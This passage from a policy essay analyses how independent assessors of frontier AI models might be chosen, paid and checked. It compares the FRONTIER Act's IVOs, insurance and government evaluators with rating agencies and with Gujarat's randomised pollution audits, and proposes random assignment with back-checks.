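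The yearly auditor's fee could not depend on its findings, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The provisions on IVOs have no matching rule about fees and leave conflicts of interest to regulations that the Commerce Department would write within 180 days. Before licensing an IVO, the department would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry. That finding will be hard to justify if the IVO expects to earn all its fees from a few AI developers.

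A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers also relies on banning fees that depend on results. Under the draft, developers could pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Like OpenAI's promise to pay assessors regardless of what they find, such a ban still lets the developer choose whom it hires next. Hashim (2026) criticises the draft more broadly in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

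The FRONTIER Act's provisions on assessors do not limit how long an IVO can serve or set rules for dismissing one. A developer could replace an IVO after a harsh report, as long as another licensed IVO would take the work. But it could not keep the report from the government, because the IVO would have to send it to the government and the developer at the same time. The report would also have to describe any limits on the IVO's access, and officials could review redactions that seemed too broad. These rules would address much of the secrecy that allowed bond issuers to hide unwelcome ratings.

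A developer could still shop for a lenient IVO before signing a contract. Each IVO would have to give the department a plan of its tests and methods. If a developer could see several plans, or ask the IVOs about them, it could choose the IVO with the least demanding plan, much as banks used the rating agencies' software to predict a rating.

### What would keep a licensed IVO strict?

The bill's main answer is the threat that an IVO could lose its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also have to do so if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe. The IVO could then keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.

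This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too many. Rating agencies seem to have lowered their ratings to protect themselves after Dodd-Frank raised their liability, and an IVO could similarly attach a long list of warnings to every report. Clients, however, would press it to report fewer problems. Losing a client would reduce its income immediately, while revocation requires officials to discover a failure and agree on whose fault it was.

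The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection can be defended because a small IVO could never pay for a catastrophe, and the risk of a lawsuit might keep careful organisations out of the market. But Hadfield and Clark partly blamed the rating agencies' failures on protection from liability. With so few lawsuits possible, holding IVOs accountable would depend almost entirely on the department's willingness to revoke licences.

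The department could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This power would amount to a back-check if the department used it often and with a different assessor from the first. But the bill doesn't require a different assessor, or require the department to use the power at all. Congress gave the SEC similar freedom over assigned credit ratings, and the SEC never assigned any. As one safeguard, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would have to report every year on threats to the IVOs' independence.

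Supporters of the bill, including Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation's King, repeat the argument that private bodies can adapt faster than standards written into law. Capitol Releases quotes a Carnegie Endowment analyst who expects outside evaluation to build expertise quickly and reveal how companies use models internally. These are good reasons to involve private experts but weaker reasons to let the developer choose among them, because an IVO could be just as inventive if someone else assigned its clients.

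LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since released a revised version that still relies on IVOs. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it, though Trahan told Hashim and colleagues that the two were still talking.

### How much a favourable report is worth

State proposals for IVOs have relied more on rewards than on duties. Weil explains that California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed this session. Connecticut's pilot, which became law in the spring, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. A company can use its certificate in its defence, but the certificate doesn't protect it completely. Virginia has only ordered a study.

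A more valuable certificate would bring more developers into a voluntary scheme, but it would also make leniency more profitable. If protection from lawsuits saved a developer $20 million a year, it would be well worth paying a lenient IVO $2 million more than a strict one. Connecticut's weaker benefit reduces the incentive to choose a lenient IVO, but few companies may apply.

The MONITOR Act would make assessments matter most to developers, because a developer could not release its model without approval. If developers could also choose the IVO whose report led to that approval, they would have more reason to shop for a lenient one than bond issuers seeking a top rating had, because an issuer with a poor rating could still sell its bond at a lower price.

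Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign appoint their own external evaluators for models that might pose systemic risks. They don't need an external evaluator if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable. Evaluators are supposed to be qualified and independent, but the code creates no official list of them, so the developer largely decides who meets those requirements.

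Article 92 of the AI Act partially checks developers' choice of assessor. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's information is inadequate or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. These evaluators would not be beholden to the developer. How much this deters lenient assessments depends on how often the Commission uses the power, and a developer whose paperwork is in order may never be evaluated this way.

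### Accredited auditors and someone to audit them

Brundage and colleagues want a profession more like financial auditing. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The paper's many co-authors include Ball, who proposed a version of IVOs, and Weil, who criticised them, though co-authors don't necessarily agree with every claim.

Besides standard contracts to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, the proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. It would also impose a cooling-off period on people moving between developers and audit firms, in either direction. This would address a conflict of interest that most rules on fees miss, in which an auditor goes easy on a company because it might offer the auditor a job.

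The proposal is least developed on payment. Brundage and colleagues say only that the field should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A standard contract can set the scope of the assessment, the assessor's access and its right to publish, but a developer that chooses the assessor can still favor one with a reputation for leniency.

Their four assurance levels would show readers how thorough an audit had been. Companies closest to the frontier should soon move from the lowest level to the second, where auditors see more confidential information and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

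Because the levels grade the audit and not the company's safety, they should make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. They could also give developers something simple to advertise. An auditor might then claim a higher level than it had earned, and most readers couldn't tell.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality. Companies still pay the firms that audit their finances, so a board of this kind limits the harm from that arrangement but does not end it. Its inspectors would also need access to the same confidential information as the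 auditors, because they could not judge from the final reports alone whether an audit had been careful.

### Would insurers be stricter?

Weil's plan for compulsory liability insurance is meant to make mistakes costly for whoever assesses the risk. The insurer would choose its own inspectors, set the premium and refuse cover to a developer it thought reckless.

For example, three insurers might estimate that a developer will cause $8 million, $10 million and $12 million of insured damage a year, and charge accordingly. The developer buys the cheapest policy, just as it would choose the most lenient certifier. But if the true figure is $10 million, the insurer that sold it loses an average of $2 million a year. That insurer soon has to raise its price, inspect more carefully or leave the market, whereas a certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

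This works well when losses are frequent, as they might be when AI agents delete files, leak data or make bad purchases, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose instead that the $10 million represents a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion claim. An insurer that charged $8 million would have about a 90% chance of having no claims in its first ten years. It would look more profitable than a careful rival that had charged $12 million and lost the business. The managers who made the mistake might have collected their bonuses and left before anyone discovered it.

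Insurance policies also have limits. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion has a reason to prevent a disaster, but it loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion, so it would give too little attention to safeguards that make a disaster smaller. Governments could require more cover, but insurers might refuse to sell it. Insurers are already asking to exclude AI risks from policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require explicit cover when governments buy AI systems. If the state had to guarantee the largest losses, taxpayers would carry much of the risk that was supposed to make insurers careful.

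Insurers have a mixed record as inspectors. Fires were common enough for the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories to learn which equipment was dangerous. Cyber insurers also had many claims but never found a good way to verify their clients' security controls, so frequent losses are evidently not enough if the insurer can't see what the client is doing. An AI insurer would need much the same access to secret models as an IVO would.

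Insurance also depends on developers being liable, because an insurer has little reason to inspect for harms that nobody can sue over. The SAFE AI Act would give insurers more reason to inspect by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability protection of the kind SB 813 offered would reduce that incentive.

### Government evaluators

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft later. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

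Under the bill, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers could not choose their assessor. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Maloy is so far its only Republican backer.

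Taking the choice away from developers stops them from shopping for a lenient assessor, but officials have other reasons to be lenient or harsh. They may want a model for the armed forces, fear losing ground to China or be in a dispute with the company. American insurance regulators relaxed their capital rules when they took the assessment of mortgage securities away from the rating agencies. A government assessor of AI would therefore need published criteria, which the White House's current reviews lack, and some protection from being dismissed by politicians who want a particular answer.

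Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its view of the risks. Regularly rotating them between companies would help, and a government with one pool of staff could do this more easily than competing private firms could.

In response to a plan to build up private assessors from scratch, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that a government-run system could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers. It also warned that requiring assessment before release would constrain developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up.

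Assessing developers need not take many people. Repeating a study like METR's eleven-week review of research speed at Anthropic twice a year at five developers would occupy about six people. A full assessment would cover much more, including weapons, security and misuse, so it might require several times as many. The government would still struggle to match developers' salaries, and the workload would be uneven because developers release models at irregular intervals.

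Government testers without a legal right of access can test only with the developer's permission, as the American and British institutes have usually done. The SAFE AI Act would give government testers that right, which may matter as much as who employs them.

### How could random assignment work for AI?

Governments could use private assessors without letting developers choose them. In Gujarat, assigning pollution auditors at random, paying them from a common pool and back-checking their work together sharply reduced false reports. No country has tried this for AI, where there are far fewer assessors and much greater secrecy.

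Suppose a public body must find assessors for five developers, A to E. It has licensed six organisations, most of which have a reason not to assess at least one of the developers.

| Assessor | Obstacle | Can assess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | Sells monitoring tools to A and B | C, D, E |
| 3 | Its chief investigator left C last year | A, B, D, E |
| 4 | Its staff lack the security clearance needed at D and E | A, B, C |
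| 5 | Has just finished a term at E | A, B, C, D |
| 6 | Its main donor owns shares in D | A, B, C, E |

A lottery among six organisations is workable even with this many conflicts. Without conflicts, there would be 720 ways to give each developer a different assessor, and with them there are 198. A computer can list all 198 and draw one at random, which would give each developer at most a 30% chance of guessing its assessor correctly.

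Security clearance could undermine the draw, however. If only Assessors 2 and 3 had clearance for D and E, the draw for those developers would be between just two candidates. If assessors also couldn't serve the same developer twice in a row, the two would swap places each term, leaving nothing to draw. The public body should therefore arrange clearance for a few people at all six organisations before the first draw, even though some of them won't need it that year.

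Developers could object to an assessor because of a documented conflict of interest, but not because of its reputation. D has only four possible assessors, so a free veto would let it remove the strictest one every time. The public body should publish each objection and its decision. If the assessor drawn had no biologists, the assessor could hire specialists for that part of the work. The FRONTIER Act would already allow an IVO to subcontract in this way while remaining responsible for the whole report.

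The developers would pay into a common fund. If each assessment cost $3 million, and back-checks and administration together cost another $3 million, the scheme would cost $18 million a year, or $3.6 million per developer. That is about 0.1% of the yearly AI spending of a company that barely met the bill's definition of a very large developer. The law should set the amount each developer pays, because developers could otherwise weaken the scheme by bargaining over its budget.

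### Back-checks when the models are secret

A government institute that never led assessments could back-check the assessors' work. It would need to examine perhaps one developer a year instead of all five, which suits its limited capacity. In Gujarat, the back-checks were done by engineering colleges, which did not compete with the auditors. The assessor left free each year could do the checks instead, but its conflicts of interest would reveal who would not be checked. If Assessor 2 were the spare, for example, A and B would know that no back-check was coming. Six organisations that took turns checking one another would also have a reason to be lenient, since each checker would later be checked.

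The public body would choose the developer at random after the original assessor filed its report. The developer would have to keep unchanged copies of the model and the files it showed the assessor. The second team would rerun some of the tests, then read the files and write its own conclusions before seeing the first report.

An assessor should be penalised if it skipped tests or missed something obvious in the files. A difference in judgement, like the one between Anthropic and Britain's institute over Mythos 5, should not count against it. If it did, assessors would protect themselves by giving the verdict they expected the second team to reach.

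Random assignment removes an assessor's reason to please the developer, but not the temptation to save work. Suppose an assessor could save $1 million by being careless, and a back-check would expose carelessness half the time. If one developer in five has a back-check, a careless assessor has a 10% chance of being exposed, so carelessness pays unless exposure costs the assessor more than $10 million. Losing its licence might not cost that much. An assessor that worked in five years out of six, doing one assessment in each and making a $500,000 profit on it, would lose only about $4 million over ten years.

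Planted flaws would help to close that gap if the public body used them in every assessment, not only when licensing assessors. If a careless assessor had a 50% chance of being exposed by missing them, carelessness would be unprofitable once exposure cost more than $2 million, so the threat of losing the licence would be enough to deter it. Planting flaws in a developer's model or records needs its cooperation, so someone would have to make sure the developer didn't tell the assessor where they were.

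Rotating assessors would expose each developer's secrets to more outsiders. Annual rotation would let six organisations see them over six years. Two-year terms would reduce that to three and give each team time to learn how the company works. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems might also summarise or analyse files too sensitive to share directly. An assessor that relied on such a summary would have to check that the developer's own model had not left out the important parts.

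Congress could build most of this system by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licences, access, reports to the government and repeat assessments. The amendments would have to let someone other than the developer select the IVO, send the fees through a common fund and require some random back-checks. Five developers are too few to compare two systems reliably, so an experiment on the scale of Gujarat's would not be possible. The public body could still use planted flaws to measure directly how many problems each assessor found.
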